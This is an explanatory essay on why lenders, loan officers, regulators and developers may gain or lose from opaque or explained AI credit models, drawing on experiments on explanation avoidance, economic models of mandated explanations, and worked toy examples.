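*How Humans Judge Machines* found that handing work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility further up the chain of command, which is not always where an executive would like it. Lower down, the effect may be the opposite. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented AI as an employee, individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points and the accountability attributed to the AI rose by 8. The managers also found 18% fewer errors, so their employers would have been worse off.

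People might be just as forgiving of a scorecard that anyone could read, so these effects may not depend on technical opacity. A company can also gain by giving no explanation, because that hides facts that would cause outrage. In an experiment with about 200 people in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants found hiring decisions more unfair when the explanation was discriminatory than when there was none. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may also blame explainable systems more because those systems seem more capable and intentional. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) showed experimentally that a company that has to give an explanation can still choose the one that draws the least criticism.

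### Choosing not to know

The bank's own staff may prefer not to know the reason for a score. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports 2,512 participants. Each saw two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI model gave less than a 10% chance of defaulting and one whom it gave more than 90%. Participants could follow the model and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

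In the study reported in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, half the participants were due to get a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and the other half a $1 bonus that depended on repayment. Most could choose whether to see an explanation, which might reveal that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. Of those who had the choice, about 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% at the explanation.

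An online summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. A mere dislike of extra reading would not explain this, since it would have led participants to avoid every kind of explanation. Chan (2025) had planned this comparison in advance in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, using odd and even phone numbers.

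When the explanations showed that race and gender had counted against a borrower, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both loans, a rise from about 18% to 26%. If 550 of every 1,000 loan officers skipped such an explanation but would have reacted like those who saw it, skipping it would change about 41 decisions. The true number could be higher, because those who avoid an explanation may be the people it would have troubled most.

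This gain depends on technical opacity more than the others do. A loan officer who adds up the points on a scorecard can't help seeing that one line takes points off for being a woman. A neural network gives only the score, and somebody has to ask separately for the reason. A bank could get the same effect by hiding its scorecard from the loan officer, but with a network it doesn't have to hide anything.

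Choosing not to know about a bias offers little protection once others learn of that choice. Chan let participants pay to reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Employees would therefore have less reason to avoid the explanation if their bank recorded who opened it.

### Secrecy that protects other people

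Some secrecy benefits customers as well. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of 10,000 euros each, and two borrowers default and repay nothing. The other 98 must cover a loss of 20,000 euros, or about 204 euros each. If the lender publishes its rules and this helps two more borrowers who will default get loans, the remaining 96 must cover 40,000 euros, or about 417 euros each. Honest borrowers therefore gain from secrecy about anything applicants can fake, but not about facts the lender can verify, such as taxed income. Publishing a rule benefits everyone if it leads applicants to pay off their debts.

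Explanations can also reveal personal data. One program copies its counterfactuals from accepted people in the training data. If the bank's software did the same, a letter saying "You would have been accepted with an income of 41,300 euros and debts of 7,850" might contain another customer's exact figures. In a small town, the applicant might recognise whose they are. Publishing the training data would help auditors but expose everyone in it.

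Explanations also make a model easier to steal. When both neurons in the toy loan network are active, the score is −0.85 × income − 0.9 × debt + 3.85, with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros. A rival who sees only scores needs three well-chosen applications to work out these numbers. If the bank's letter gives the score and the effect of each input, one letter is enough. With 20 inputs, the rival would need 21 scores, but still only one letter. An attacker could use the same figures to find the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision.

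Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, list stolen intellectual property, copycats and attacks among the reasons firms might give for withholding explanations. But they knew of no research showing that explanations had led to any of these.

All these benefits come from keeping the system secret from the public, so showing it to an auditor bound by confidentiality need not remove them. Technical opacity adds little to these benefits and can undermine them. A lender that can't explain its own model may not notice that applicants have learned to game it.

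### When simple models are worse than explained ones

If companies disclose too little about their systems because they profit from opacity, a law could require them to explain those systems. Economists have modelled the effects of such a law, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator that wants something different from the lender it oversees. The regulator can't take in a complex model, only a short description of it that uses a few variables. It can insist on a model simple enough to read in full, or it can allow a complex one and set limits on the description. Let f be the lender's preferred score for each applicant, g the regulator's preferred score, and s any model simple enough for the regulator to read. Allowing the complex model is better for the regulator when:

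min E[(f − g − s)²] < min E[(g − s)²]

E is the average over applicants, and each side uses the s that makes it smallest. In words, the disagreement between the two parties must be easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model.

In the following made-up example, the regulator can read only one variable at a time. Applicants differ in whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home, which the regulator considers risky in a recession. This gives four groups of equal size, and each score is the percentage chance of repayment.

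| Applicant | Regulator's ideal | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Past default only | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Credit line only | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Both | 30 | 40 | 15 |

The best one-variable model gives 85 points to people without a past default and 45 to the rest. It differs from the regulator's ideal by 5 points for half the applicants and 15 for the other half, so its average squared error is 125.

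Lender A disagrees with the regulator only about credit lines. The regulator can let it keep its complex model and require an average score of 55 for people with a credit line and 75 for those without. Lender A then lowers two groups' scores by 10 points and matches the ideal exactly. Lender B already has those averages, so it passes the same check. But every score it gives is wrong by 15 points, for an average squared error of 225, and the regulator would do better to make Lender B use the simple model.

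Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. An unrestricted lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a very simple model cut the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. When the lender could use a complex model, but with limits on a general-purpose description of it, the gap was 0.9 points. When the description focused on the variables most closely related to minority status, the gap was close to zero and the predictions remained good.

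These results assume that the regulator knows the data well enough to work out its own ideal and that the lender otherwise only tries to predict repayment. They therefore don't cover lenders that design a model to fool the check. The complex models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. A regulator that knows which applicants belong to a minority could measure the approval gap directly, without a description of the model.

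### How compulsory explanations could hurt customers

More surprisingly, Mohammadi and colleagues find in a model of two competing firms that explaining more forces the firms to compete on price. Customers in the model differ in how much they value quality and in which firm's explanations suit them. Each firm can charge more to the customers its explanations suit. As both firms explain more, either one will satisfy any customer, so they lose this advantage.

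The table uses illustrative figures to apply their equations to two equally good lenders with different explanation methods and 1,000 customers. A badly fitting explanation costs a customer up to 100 euros, and each lender spends 1,000 euros on quality.

| Share of each decision explained | Price per customer | Profit of each lender |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 euros | 9,000 euros |
| 96% | 4 euros | 1,000 euros |
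| 98% | 2 euros | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −1,000 euros |

A law requiring full explanations would drive both lenders out of the market, leaving customers with neither explanations nor loans. Without a law, each lender would explain a share of 1 − 1/(36βt), or 96% here, where β measures how fast quality becomes expensive and t is the cost of a bad fit. They would hold back the last 4%, even though explaining it costs nothing, because withholding it softens competition, which is another gain from secrecy.

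In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, compulsory explanation generally raises total welfare if the regulator sets the right level, which is sometimes below 100%. When customers care little about explanations, a compulsory rule does no better than an optional one.

The model leaves out gaming and theft, both of which would strengthen the case against explanations. It also assumes that customers can see quality, unlike buyers in a market for lemons, and that every customer buys from one of the two firms. Real lenders could compete on service or branches instead of leaving the market. Above all, customers in the model like explanations but never use them to correct an error, prove discrimination or sue, so the model can't show whether a legal right to reasons is worth having.

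Explanations can also hurt people by making bad advice persuasive. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. On these figures, explanations help on balance if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, and they would add about 3.4 points to accuracy if it is right 90% of the time. A law requiring explanations for a system that is right less than about 52% of the time would do harm, and it would be better to withdraw the system.

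### What opacity costs developers

A developer can benefit from secrecy, but technical opacity mostly costs it money. Suresh and colleagues point out that the developers of a medical tool need to monitor its performance and understand how to improve it. With a scorecard, a developer can delete a bad line. In the toy loan network, neuron B caused the woman with an income of 30,000 euros to be refused a loan because her income was too high. If the developer removes the neuron, her score rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and she gets the loan. But someone with the same income and debts of 50,000 euros also gets one, with a score that rises from −3.2 to 0.6, because neuron B had also lowered the scores of people with heavy debts. If the developer retrains the network instead, the clean tests of the old version no longer count for the new one.

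A developer therefore benefits most from a system that it can explain but its competitors can't, so it has a reason to pay for interpretability research even if it never explains anything to an applicant.

Customers may also avoid a product whose outputs can't be explained. Ramachandram and colleagues argue that doctors can't confidently combine an AI's advice with their own judgement unless they know which factors influenced it. They don't measure how many sales developers lose this way. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust, but what people say about transparency doesn't reliably predict what they will pay for it.

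In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict whether a borrower would repay a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since a label based on the gap would now be a mistake. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through this reasoning. A developer may therefore have to teach its customers what good explanations are for before anyone will pay for them.
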